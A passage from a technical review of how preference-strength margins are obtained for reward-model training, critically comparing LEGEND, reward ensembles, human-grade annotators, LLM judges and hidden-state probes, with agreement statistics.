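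Equal-frequency binning may not hide noise very well either. If the projections follow a bell curve, most pairs lie near the middle, where the bins are narrow. The two central bins are each about a quarter of a standard deviation wide, while the top bin covers everything more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Two pairs near the middle that differ by 0.3 standard deviations always get different margins, but pairs at 1.3 and 3 standard deviations above the mean get the same margin. Bins of equal width would treat small differences the same way everywhere, but very few pairs would get extreme margins.

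### What happens to a negative projection

A negative projection means that the chosen answer is less safe than the rejected one by the annotator's measure. Binning turns these negative values into positive margins. Under the paper's rule, the pair with projection −0.2 goes into the lowest of the three bins and gets a margin of +1/3. With ten bins, a negative projection normally becomes 0.1, but some become 0.2 or more if over a tenth of the pairs in a dataset have negative projections.

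One example that Feng and colleagues print from their released data seems to be such a case. Someone asks for the home address of a US senator. The chosen answer begins with "Sure" and asks what the question is, while the rejected answer declines to give the address. The rejected answer looks safer, so the human label is probably reversed. The margin for this pair is 0.0.

A margin of zero is a sensible result for a doubtful label, but the paper's rule can't produce it, because the lowest level should be 0.1. The code may number the bins from 0 to 9 instead of from 1 to 10, which would give margins from 0.0 to 0.9, or it may set negative projections to zero. The two other printed examples have margins of 0.4 and 0.9, which fit both explanations. The notes that Feng and colleagues published with their code list three scripts, which generate the harmful answers, compute the safety direction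 and annotate the dataset, but they don't give the binning rule. The rule could be checked in the annotation script or against the range of the released margins. A maximum of 0.9 would suggest that the bins are numbered from zero, while a maximum of 1 with some zeros would suggest that negative projections are set to zero.

The discrepancy hardly matters for training, because a margin of 0.1 has almost no effect. With either value, the reward model still learns to prefer the answer that begins with "Sure". Keeping the minus sign would reduce the damage, since at a score gap of 0.5 a margin of −1 would lower the pair's gradient weight from 0.378 to 0.182. Alternatively, someone could check every pair with a clearly negative projection. Feng and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for future work, in which a person would review a pair if both answers contain unsafe keywords but the margin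 is large.

### Harmlessness or refusal?

The printed examples also raise doubts about what the safety direction measures. In the senator pair, which has a margin of 0.0, the rejected answer is a refusal. In the pair with a margin of 0.4, a user praises a racist organisation. The chosen answer asks why anyone would say that, and the rejected answer joins in the praise, so neither refuses. In the pair with a margin of 0.9, the user asks about stealing from a shop. The chosen answer pleads ignorance, which is close to a refusal, and the rejected answer discusses the best time of day to do it.

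Many people would think endorsing a racist organisation is at least as bad as musing about the best time to shoplift. The margins seem to depend more on which answer refuses than on how much harm the other one does. Three examples are too few to establish this, but a direction built entirely from refusals would probably produce this pattern.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) also provides independent evidence of this separation. Hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction cluster mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the last token of the whole input cluster by whether the model refuses. These experiments don't test LEGEND directly because they examine instructions rather than finished answers. But LEGEND uses the same question on both sides of each comparison, so any effect of the question's own harmfulness largely cancels, leaving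 mainly the contrast between refusing and complying.

This matters because many safe answers are not refusals. The best answer about the wasp nest recommends a pest controller, which has little in common with "I cannot answer that". Its hidden state may still lie on the safe side of the petrol answer if going along with a harmful request has something in common with giving dangerous advice, but the construction does not guarantee this. Chehbouni and colleagues found that clear refusals are a small minority of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF.

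The direction is also built without intermediate degrees of harm, because the AdvBench pairs contrast only full compliance with outright refusal. LEGEND assumes that a mildly harmful answer, such as the broom answer, will fall between the two. A more demanding way to build the direction would use varied safe answers, including helpful ones, and harmful answers of known severity. Ji and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF could supply some of these answers.

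### Choosing the annotator

Reward models trained on the 13B annotator's margins were less accurate on average than those trained on the 7B annotator's. Feng and colleagues noticed that the 13B margins were more tightly concentrated around the centre, and took this as a sign that the 13B model was worse at telling harmless answers from harmful ones.

They measure this concentration by kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the mean and a few lie very far from it. If z is the distance of a projection from the mean in standard deviations, the kurtosis is

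$$\text{kurtosis} = \text{average of } z^4 - 3$$

Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution, the bell curve, a kurtosis of zero. Some authors leave this step out, but Feng and colleagues must be subtracting it, because some of their values are below 1, the minimum for the average of z⁴.

| Annotator | HH-RLHF (harmless) | Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.91 | 1.26 |

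Feng and colleagues advise choosing the annotator with the lower kurtosis, which requires no human grades or trial reward models. But they call this a preliminary heuristic, and it is based on a comparison of two annotators.

The explanation also has a problem, because equal-frequency binning keeps only the order of the projections and discards the shape of their distribution before the margins reach the reward model. For example, cubing every projection would greatly increase the kurtosis of a bell curve without changing the binned margins. High kurtosis therefore can't harm the reward model directly. At most, it is a sign that the annotator puts the pairs in a worse order.

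The two annotators order the pairs differently. The rank correlation between their margins, which would be 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.66 on HH-RLHF and 0.79 on Safe-RLHF. Kurtosis doesn't show which order is better. Comparing each annotator's margins with a small set of human grades would test this more directly. At the rate Feng and colleagues paid, having three people grade 100 pairs would cost about $60.

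### How long the annotation takes

Feng and colleagues compared LEGEND's speed with that of a reward ensemble. The ensemble method trains several reward models on the preference pairs and uses their average score difference on each pair as that pair's margin. They ran both methods on the same machine, with four A6000 GPUs.

| Method | HH-RLHF (minutes) | Safe-RLHF (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| LEGEND, 7B annotator | 23 | 21 |
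| One 410M reward model | 25 | 24 |
| Three 410M reward models | 75 | 72 |
| One 7B reward model | 92 | 84 |
| Three 7B reward models | 276 | 252 |

On both datasets, LEGEND takes a twelfth as long as three 7B reward models. It is only two or three minutes faster than a single reward model with 410 million parameters, so the time saved depends heavily on which reward models it replaces.

The figures for LEGEND cover computing the safety direction and running the annotator over the dataset, but not the Alpaca fine-tuning. The figures for the ensembles do include training the reward models. Feng and colleagues' description of LEGEND as training-free is true only for someone who already has a suitable annotator.

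The uncounted training time could be substantial. Most of the 84 minutes for one 7B reward model on Safe-RLHF presumably went on training with 9,000 pairs, or 18,000 answers. At that rate, one pass through Alpaca's 52,000 examples would take about four hours, nearly as long as all three 7B reward models. This estimate is crude, because Alpaca's examples may well be shorter, which would reduce the time, and several passes would increase it. But someone who starts from a base model and has only one dataset to label could lose most of the twelvefold advantage.

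However, the annotator only has to be fine-tuned once. The same annotator labelled both datasets, and it could label any further English harmlessness dataset without more training, whereas a reward ensemble normally has to train on each new dataset. At LEGEND's overall rate on Safe-RLHF, about 0.14 seconds per pair, a million pairs would take around 39 hours on the same machine. Other researchers can skip the fine-tuning too, because the 7B annotator is available on Hugging Face as ColFeng's *llama2-7b-legend-annotator*, under a non-commercial licence.

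## What other ways can a model grade a preference?

LEGEND gets its margins from the contrast between refusing and complying, and it needs no human preferences to find its safety direction. Other methods estimate the size of a preference from the preference pairs, a few thousand human grades, a larger model's judgement, or a small classifier applied to hidden states. The source largely determines what the margin measures and how much work it takes to obtain.

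### Averaging several reward models

A reward model trained on plain preference pairs already gives every pair a margin, because it scores both answers. One model's score difference is noisy, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averaged their differences. For M reward models, the average gap is

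$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left[r_k(x, y_c) - r_k(x, y_r)\right]$$

Labels that record only the winner can still yield distances, just as chess ratings give a gap between two players who have never met, based on their games against others. The petrol answer would lose to almost anything, including answers about as bad as the broom answer, so its score should end up lower than the broom answer's. But most answers in a preference dataset appear in only one pair, so the reward model has to infer distances from similar answers to other prompts, which works only if the dataset has enough of them.

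Wang, Zheng and colleagues ranked the HH-RLHF pairs by their average gap and found three groups. In roughly the lowest fifth, the average was negative, so the reward models preferred the rejected answer even after training on labels that favored the other one. Training on these pairs alone made a reward model worse on held-out data, and reversing their labels helped. The next fifth had averages near zero, and a model trained on them did about as well as guessing. The remaining pairs had clear preferences.

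The adaptive margin is the average gap (m = d̄), which is subtracted in the loss given earlier. It is already in the units of the reward scores, so it needs no rescaling. Unlike LEGEND's binned margins, it can also be negative, which reduces the influence of pairs that appear mislabelled from the ensemble's scores.

Averaging ten models shrinks their independent errors by a factor of about three, but it does not reduce the errors they share. If the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, all ten models will probably learn the same bias, and the margins will then reinforce it.

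The method also takes a lot of compute. Feng and colleagues needed 84 to 92 minutes to train one 7B reward model, so training ten would take about 14 to 15 hours on their machine.

### Training an annotator on human grades

The most direct approach is to collect some human grades and train a model to predict the rest. *LRHP* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) did this in two stages with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model processes both answers in one text that ends with a special token, whose hidden state represents the pair.

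In the first stage, the model learned to classify which of the two answers was better, using 849,000 preference pairs from nine datasets. Although the name stands for "Learning Representations for Human Preferences", an AI model supplied the ratings for the 321,000 pairs that come from UltraFeedback. In the second stage, four students graded about 3,200 pairs from 1 (negligibly better, or unsure) to 4 (significantly better), following Meta's scheme. The researchers rescaled the grades, used 3,000 of the pairs to train the model to predict the rescaled grades, and kept the rest for testing.

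The predicted margins had a rank correlation of 0.604 with the human grades. With only about 200 test pairs, the uncertainty range is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Wang and colleagues don't report how well the four students agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how much the predictions could improve. A model trained on the same grades without the first stage did worse at every sample size tested.

The LRHP paper tested its margins in policy training, not in a reward model. DPO derives a score for each answer from how much training has changed the answer's probability, so developers can subtract a margin in DPO too. The most useful comparison is with SimPO, a variant of DPO that subtracts the same margin for every pair. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of a baseline model, a Llama 3 policy model had a length-adjusted win rate of 45.6% with LRHP's margins, 44.7% with SimPO's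 fixed margin, and 43.2% with margins from an annotator that had skipped the first stage. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the figures were 35.7%, 33.8% and 31.4%, in the same order.

So margins that vary from pair to pair can be worse than a fixed margin if the annotator is poor. The evidence is limited, because both annotators beat the fixed margin on these two measures with a Mistral policy model, and some of the baseline results come from an earlier paper.

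LRHP's margins also need not add up, because the annotator reads the two answers together. LEGEND's raw projection for A over C always equals the projection for A over B plus the one for B over C, whereas LRHP could give all three wasp pairs a grade of 3. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it could not reproduce those margins exactly. But an annotator that sees both answers can compare details that separate scores might miss.

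Human grading is cheap. At Feng and colleagues' rate of 20 cents a pair, grading 3,200 pairs once would cost $640. The first stage took more than 36 hours on eight A800 GPUs (at least 288 GPU-hours), but it only has to be done once. The students graded the overall difference between the answers, so harmlessness margins would require new grades for the second stage.

### Asking a larger model for a grade

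A developer can also prompt a capable model to grade each answer and use the difference between the grades as the margin, which requires no human labels. The criterion is in the prompt, so the developer can easily change it from overall quality to harmlessness.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, used GPT-4o or the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the "teacher" that writes the grades, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward model on them. They took 10,000 prompts and had four other models answer them. For each prompt, the teacher graded two of the answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The reward model then learned to reproduce the difference between the grades:

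$$L = (d - m)^2$$

Here d is again the gap between the reward scores, and m is the difference between the grades. As with MMPO, training stops widening the gap once it reaches its target.

This loss is very sensitive to mistaken grades. The push is 2(m − d), so at a gap of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives a push of 1 and a margin of 9 gives a push of 17. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, with or without a subtracted margin, the push never exceeds 1.

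Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of using the same teachers' grades. The figures below are accuracies on RewardBench.

| Use of the grades | GPT-4o: overall | GPT-4o: safety | Qwen3: overall | Qwen3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only (plain loss) | 70.3 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| Margin subtracted | 70.4 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 79.9 |
| Margin as soft target | 71.6 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
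| Score gap fitted to margin | 72.7 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Each score fitted to its own grade | 74.5 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 79.1 |

Every method that uses the size of the grades did better on safety than the plain loss, though one did so by only 0.3 points. Subtracting the margin did little for overall accuracy, possibly because the margins are raw differences of up to 9 points, and on that scale the loss hardly distinguishes large margins from moderate ones.

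A margin may not be necessary. The method in the last row fits each score to its own grade, which worked better overall than fitting the gap when GPT-4o was the teacher but worse when Qwen3 was. If a teacher grades every answer anyway, a developer might reasonably train on the grades without computing a margin.

The full RM-Distiller method has two more parts. The teacher edits the rejected answer as lightly as possible to produce a better one, which gives pairs that differ mainly in quality. The reward model also keeps learning to predict the teacher's own answers, to retain its general language ability. Both additions together brought overall accuracy to 79.5 with GPT-4o and 80.2 with Qwen3. Fitting the gap accounts for 2.4 of the 9.2 points gained over the plain loss with GPT-4o, and 3.9 of the 8.4 with Qwen3. In reinforcement learning, the full method raised the length-adjusted win rate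 on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.9 to 2.7 points over a plain reward model, but that test doesn't isolate the effect of the margins.

The edited pairs also exposed a weakness of written grades. When the teacher graded two nearly identical answers directly, it often gave them the same or almost the same grade. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave it the rejected answer's earlier grade and the teacher's own account of what was wrong, then asked it to grade the edited version. With Qwen3 as the teacher, this raised overall accuracy from 75.8 to 78.7. The larger margins were evidently useful, but they are partly a product of the prompt, since a teacher that has just explained how it improved an answer is likely to grade it higher.

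Keeping only edited pairs with a margin above 3 points gave the best result, 80.2. The paper reports 79.2 for keeping every edited pair with a positive margin, but the four category scores beside that figure average 76.9, so the filter may have helped more than the reported figure suggests.

Training the reward model took only about 3 GPU-hours, excluding the teacher's computation. For each prompt, the teacher has to write an answer, grade two others, edit one and grade the result, which adds up to about 40,000 calls for 10,000 prompts.

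### Reading a grade from token probabilities

Models write their grades token by token, usually with some randomness, so a single written grade is unreliable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 models grade the answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each. The most consistent models gave their most frequent grade 70 to 80% of the time, and some others gave theirs only 40 to 50%.

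The grades also bunched near the top of the scale. Llama 3.3 70B gave both answers the same grade in 42.5% of pairs on a five-point scale and in 27.1% on a ten-point scale. These ties would give a large share of the dataset a margin of zero.

Before the model writes its grade, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Girrbach and colleagues use these probabilities to compute an average grade:

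$$g = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k \, p(k)$$

Suppose 8 is a model's most likely grade for each of two answers. For one answer the probabilities of 7, 8 and 9 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and for the other they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The averages weighted by these probabilities are 8.2 and 7.7, so the margin is 0.5 instead of zero. The result is the same every time and requires only one pass through the model, but the developer needs access to the token probabilities.

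The table below compares the two kinds of grade. Accuracy is the average over ten sets of preference pairs, with ties between written grades broken at random. Correlation is the average agreement with ratings that people or GPT-4 gave to single answers.

| Model | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, weighted | Correlation, written | Correlation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
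| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

For Phi-4, Llama and Selene, weighting improves accuracy by 4 to 6 points but barely changes the correlation, so its main benefit may be breaking ties. The correlation test somewhat favours written grades, though, because the reference ratings are also mostly whole numbers.

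Weighting made Qwen3's grades much worse. When Girrbach and colleagues had the models rank 22 answers to each prompt, Qwen3's weighted grades had a slightly negative correlation with GPT-5 Mini's ranking. Yet the same model's written grades worked well in RM-Distiller. Weighted grades are worth checking on a small labelled sample before use.

Another option is to ask the model whether an answer is good and use the probability of "yes". This worked well for picking the better answer but poorly for measuring how much better it was. For Qwen3, accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.78, while the correlation with ratings fell from 0.53 to 0.46. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which is enough to pick the better answer but leaves little room to distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

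Girrbach and colleagues also conclude that models trained as judges do not surpass general-purpose ones, though in their results Selene-1, a specialised judge, leads Llama 3.3 70B by 2 points with either kind of grade. The 8B versions of Selene and Llama were each right on about 57% of pairs on the five-point scale, excluding ties. Prometheus 2, another specialised judge, did not follow the prompt for weighted grades and scored zero. Judge training seems to bring a small benefit at best and can limit a model to one format, so a general instruction-tuned model is a reasonable first choice of annotator.

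### Training a small reader of hidden states

A model's hidden states may contain information about quality that its written grade doesn't reflect. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hypothesize more generally that judging an answer takes much less capacity than writing one. If so, a small model might compute most of what a good judgement requires and still fail to write the right grade.

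They tested this on math and science problems. Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 graded each one from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as logic and factual accuracy. The researchers then gave the same grading prompts to four small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They left these models unchanged and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, to predict DeepSeek's grades.

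The probes typically had fewer than 100 training examples per grade. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions in a hidden state, even a linear classifier can fit random labels perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore compressed the hidden states to 50 dimensions and used cross-validation to choose among layers and classifiers.

The probes matched DeepSeek's grades much better than the small models' own written grades did. This supports the hypothesis, but the comparison favours the probes because only they were trained on DeepSeek's grades. Some of their advantage may come from learning how strictly DeepSeek grades. The test also treats DeepSeek's grades as correct and includes no harmlessness data.

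In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ran a more demanding test with human labels. They asked 50 open models to pick the better answer in each pair, and trained probes on the same models' hidden states. In one of their benchmarks, the adversarial part of LLMBar, the worse answer is designed to look better on the surface. There, the models' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the probes.

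Most of that difference could come from answer length, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the hidden states do contain information about quality that is absent from the verdicts, though much less than the uncorrected figure suggests.

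A successful probe shows only that someone can extract the information from the hidden states, not that the model used it to reach its verdict, and Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim otherwise. This hardly matters for labelling, because a margin that predicts human judgement is useful either way.

The results on safety data are much weaker. On preference pairs from PKU's safety data, the verdicts averaged over both orders were right 60.8% of the time and the best probes 64.7%. On HH-RLHF, the verdicts reached 58.2% and the probes at most 56.3%. Noisy labels probably explain part of the drop. If each crowdworker were right 73% of the time, as the agreement figures in *BeaverTails* suggest, even a perfect judge would match only 73% of the labels.

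Mukherjee and Sitaram have another explanation. Across their eight benchmarks, probes helped most where answer length predicted the human label well (a rank correlation of 0.90). Length predicts almost nothing in the two safety-related datasets, so they would expect little hidden information to recover there. But the correlation could also arise because a probe can learn to use length wherever length predicts the label. Either way, checking how well length predicts the labels is a quick test to run before training a probe on a new dataset.

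A probe that accurately picks the preferred answer may still be poor at grading the strength of the preference. Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on preference pairs. With Phi-4, the probes reached an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for written grades, but their correlation with ratings was only 0.46, compared with 0.59 for written grades. The researchers suspect that training on a yes-or-no target pushes the outputs towards the extremes. If so, the order of the grades may still be reliable, and the probe did rank the 22 answers slightly better than the written grades did. Binning the outputs as LEGEND does would keep that order and remove the distortion.

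### Trained probes and LEGEND's direction

LEGEND also reads hidden states with a linear function, but derives that function from a constructed contrast instead of human labels. A trained probe can learn whatever distinctions its labels contain. With suitable grades, the probe could learn that a warning about petrol is safe even though it isn't a refusal, or that the broom answer is only mildly harmful.

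A probe trained on preference labels also learns their errors. Many of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF are nonsense or still harmful, and a probe trained on that dataset might learn to score evasive answers as harmless. LEGEND's direction can't pick up these errors, so its projections are a more independent check on the human labels.

Girrbach and colleagues tried something between the two, training some probes without preference labels by treating answers from stronger models as chosen and answers from weaker models as rejected. On preference pairs, these probes were almost as accurate as probes trained on labelled data (0.79 compared with 0.80 with Phi-4). But when ranking many answers, their correlation with GPT-5 Mini's ranking was 0.33, compared with 0.43 for the label-trained probes. Part of that gap may be because the labelled training prompts came from the same collection as the test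 prompts. Still, it suggests that a constructed contrast can be enough to pick the better answer but is less reliable for finer distinctions, which is also a concern for LEGEND.

### The methods compared

| Method | Labels needed | Model size | Output scale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGEND | None for the direction; a human preference for each pair | 7B | Ten levels up to 1 | May measure refusal more than harm |
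| Reward ensemble | Preference pairs | Several reward models, up to 7B each | Reward-score units, can be negative | Repeats errors that all the reward models share |
| LRHP | 849,000 preference pairs and 3,000 human grades | 8B | Continuous, from four human grades | Needs new human grades for each criterion |
| Written grade | None | 14B or larger in RM-Distiller | Whole numbers from 1 to 10 for each answer | Frequent ties and unstable grades |
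| Probability-weighted grade | None | 14B to 70B in the tests above | Continuous, from 1 to 10 for each answer | Fails with some models |
| Trained probe | A few hundred grades, or preference pairs | From 0.6B | A grade from 1 to 5, or a probability | Little or no gain on safety data so far |

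## How well do the labelled margins match human judgement?

A margin is useful if it is large where people see a large difference between two answers and small where they see little. Feng and colleagues checked this on 100 randomly chosen preference pairs from HH-RLHF and 100 from Safe-RLHF. LEGEND's margins matched the human grades more often than those of a three-model reward ensemble did, on 47% versus 29% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 46% versus 30% of the Safe-RLHF pairs. But these rates are hard to interpret unless we know how often guesses would match the grades and how often people agree with each other.

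### What the experts graded

Three experts read each pair of answers, knowing which one was the chosen answer, and graded how much better it was. The options were "negligibly better/unsure", "slightly better" and "distinctly superior", a shortened version of Meta's scale. A vote settled the final grade, but each expert could pick a different grade, and the paper doesn't explain what happened in that case.

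The instructions listed relevance, clarity, completeness and appropriate tone as well as harmlessness. These criteria can conflict when the question is harmful, because a detailed plan for a bank robbery is complete and relevant. An expert who gave weight to completeness would see a smaller gap between that plan and a refusal than an expert who judged only harmlessness. Some of LEGEND's disagreement with the experts may therefore come from the difference in criteria.

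The scale was also ambiguous about direction. The experts were supposed to judge how much better the chosen answer was, but the top grade is defined as one response surpassing "the other". An expert who thought the rejected answer was much better might have picked either the lowest grade or the highest.

To compare the margins with these grades, Feng and colleagues sorted the margins into three groups by equal-frequency binning. The table shows how closely LEGEND's groups matched the human grades. Each number is a count out of 100 pairs.

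| LEGEND's margin | HH-RLHF: negligible | HH-RLHF: slight | HH-RLHF: distinct | Safe-RLHF: negligible | Safe-RLHF: slight | Safe-RLHF: distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 7 | 8 | 31 | 5 | 8 |
| Middle | 14 | 14 | 5 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 26 | 24 | 59 | 19 | 22 |

### Correcting for chance

The experts saw little or no difference in at least half of the pairs. An annotator that always answered "negligibly better" would therefore match them on 50% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 59% of the Safe-RLHF pairs, more than LEGEND did on either dataset. But it would be useless, because it would give every pair the same margin.

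Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement p_o with p_e, the agreement expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated but each grade remained as common as it is:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. An annotator that always gives the same answer gets exactly 0. Feng and colleagues don't report kappa, but it can be calculated from their published tables. On HH-RLHF, LEGEND graded 37% of pairs low and the experts graded 50% low, so by chance both would grade 18.5% of pairs low. Adding the other two grades brings the expected agreement to 34.3%. The observed agreement was 47%, so kappa is (0.47 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343) = 0.19.

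| Annotator and dataset | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGEND, HH-RLHF | 47% | 34% | 0.19 |
| LEGEND, Safe-RLHF | 46% | 38% | 0.14 |
| Three-model ensemble, HH-RLHF | 29% | 34% | −0.08 |
| Three-model ensemble, Safe-RLHF | 30% | 34% | −0.07 |

LEGEND's margins have a weak relationship with the human grades, and the ensemble's have almost no relationship with them. With only 100 pairs per dataset, the rough 95% range for LEGEND is 0.04 to 0.34 on HH-RLHF and −0.02 to 0.29 on Safe-RLHF. Giving half credit for near misses, such as "slight" instead of "distinct", changes LEGEND's values only to 0.16 and 0.14 and lowers the ensemble's to −0.17 and −0.11.

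Of the 24 HH-RLHF pairs that the experts graded as distinctly different, the ensemble put 17 in its low group and only 4 in its high group. The ambiguous scale might explain this. If the reward models strongly preferred the rejected answer, the pair got a negative margin and went into the low group. An expert who also preferred the rejected answer might have marked the same pair as distinct. The ensemble would then have measured a large difference, but binning would have hidden it. Checking those 17 pairs by hand would show whether this happened.

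### How much of the disagreement comes from binning?

Equal-frequency binning puts about a third of a dataset's pairs in each group, however similar the answers are. The experts put half or more of the pairs in the lowest grade, so the groups can't match the experts' grades perfectly even if LEGEND ranks every pair correctly.

On HH-RLHF, LEGEND put 37 pairs in the low group, 33 in the middle and 30 in the high group, while the experts put 50, 26 and 24. With those totals, they could agree on at most 37 + 26 + 24 = 87 of the 100 pairs. On Safe-RLHF, the maximum is 85. Binning therefore accounts for at most 13 of the 53 mismatches on HH-RLHF and 15 of the 54 on Safe-RLHF.

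Most of the remaining mismatches must come from the order of the margins or from noise in the human grades. If LEGEND had ranked the pairs as the experts did, all 24 distinct pairs in HH-RLHF would be in its high group. Only 11 were, and random placement would have put about 7 there. On Safe-RLHF, 8 of the 22 distinct pairs were in the high group, compared with the 6 or 7 expected from random placement. The experts saw a negligible difference in about half of the pairs in LEGEND's high group.

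Equal-frequency binning gives large margins to many pairs that people would give almost none, which is a problem for training. With ten levels, LEGEND's average margin is 0.55. Scoring the three human grades as 0, 0.5 and 1 gives averages of 0.37 for HH-RLHF and 0.32 for Safe-RLHF. A developer could correct this by having people grade a small sample and setting the bin boundaries to match the proportions of their grades. This would change how many pairs get each margin but not how the pairs are ranked.

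### GPT-4 as a grader

Feng and colleagues also gave the scale to GPT-4, as a stand-in for a human grader. It rated 91 of the HH-RLHF pairs and 56 of the Safe-RLHF pairs distinctly different, compared with the experts' 24 and 22. They don't publish a pair-by-pair comparison between GPT-4 and the experts, but the totals imply that GPT-4 matched the experts on at most 33 of the 100 HH-RLHF pairs and at most 62 of the Safe-RLHF pairs.

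LEGEND and GPT-4 agreed with human judgement on 33% and 32% of the pairs, respectively, with kappas of 0.04 and 0.00. Feng and colleagues accept that their prompt may have influenced the grades. The result dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer models, but it does show that a grader can grade so generously that nearly every pair gets the same margin.

### Do the annotators agree with each other?

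Rank correlations between different annotators' margins avoid the binning problem, and Feng and colleagues calculated them over the full training sets. The correlations between LEGEND's 7B and 13B annotators are the 0.66 and 0.79 given earlier. Correlations are higher within the ensemble, at 0.98 on HH-RLHF and 0.95 on Safe-RLHF between a single reward model's margins and the three-model average.

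The correlations between the two methods are much lower, at 0.31 on HH-RLHF and −0.08 on Safe-RLHF for LEGEND's 7B annotator and the three-model ensemble. Feng and colleagues conclude that the methods use different criteria and might complement each other.

A less favourable explanation for the near-zero correlation on Safe-RLHF is that at least one of the two annotators hardly measures severity. If two annotators measure the same thing and make independent errors, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their correlations with the truth. Two annotators that each correlated at 0.6 with true severity would therefore correlate at about 0.36 with each other. The human grades suggest that the ensemble is the weak annotator, although LEGEND's own result on Safe-RLHF is barely distinguishable from chance.

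High agreement between versions of the same method is no evidence of accuracy either, because they can share the same errors.

### How consistent are people about strength?

A kappa of 0.19 is hard to judge without knowing how well another person would have done, and Feng and colleagues don't report how often their three experts agreed. Suppose each person gives a pair its most popular grade 60% of the time and each of the other two grades 20% of the time. A fourth person would match the vote of the first three on about 48% of pairs, which is close to LEGEND's result. If people gave the most popular grade 80% of the time, the fourth person would match the vote on about 74%, and LEGEND would be far behind. Each expert's grades would show which case is closer.

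Research on other kinds of answers suggests that people's preferences are not very consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. When ten of them repeated 75 judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices, they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time.

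| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 32% includes people who changed to "about the same", so actual reversals were less common. If we ignore those ties and assume mistakes on the two days were independent, the rates imply that people expressed their settled preference 71% of the time when they called it slight and 85% when they called it strong. Strong preferences would be about half as likely to be wrong, which supports giving them more weight in training, at least when people assign the grades.

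But the difference between the two rates could easily be chance, since it rests on 75 judgements by ten people. The researchers also measured only whether the direction of each preference stayed the same. Someone who changed from "much better" to "slightly better" counted as consistent, so the grades could be less consistent than these figures indicate. People may also be more consistent when judging answers about petrol and wasp nests than when judging how personal they want an answer to be.

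People can disagree with one another even when each person's judgements are consistent. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from 25 people on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The annotators could mark a strong or weak preference for either answer. They often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

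An average margin near zero can mean that everyone thinks the answers are equally good, or that half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. The lowest grade in Feng and colleagues' study is similarly ambiguous, since it combines "negligibly better" with "unsure". For harmlessness, a pair that divides people probably deserves a closer look, unlike a pair of equally safe answers.

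Jiang and colleagues also found that scores from language models, reward models and models prompted as judges correlated less strongly with human ratings on pairs that were close or disputed. Part of that drop is statistical, because selecting close pairs reduces the variation in human ratings, which lowers correlations. Still, an annotator model's help would be most useful on close pairs, and its grades are probably least reliable there.

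### Asking which preference is stronger

Researchers can ask people which of two preference pairs shows the bigger difference, instead of asking them to grade each difference. Most people would find it hard to say whether the pest controller answer beats the broom answer by 0.3 or 0.4, but they could easily say that it beats the petrol answer by more than it beats the broom answer.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that numerical ratings are poorly calibrated because people who agree on which answer is better can still give it different scores. They cite earlier research that found comparisons more reliable than ratings, and extend the idea to judging which of two preferences is stronger.

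Such a judgement doesn't give a margin directly. It shows only that one gap should be larger than another, so Chittepu and colleagues use the weaker pair's current gap as the margin for the stronger pair. If d_s is the score gap for the stronger preference and d_w the gap for the weaker one, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(d_s - d_w)$$

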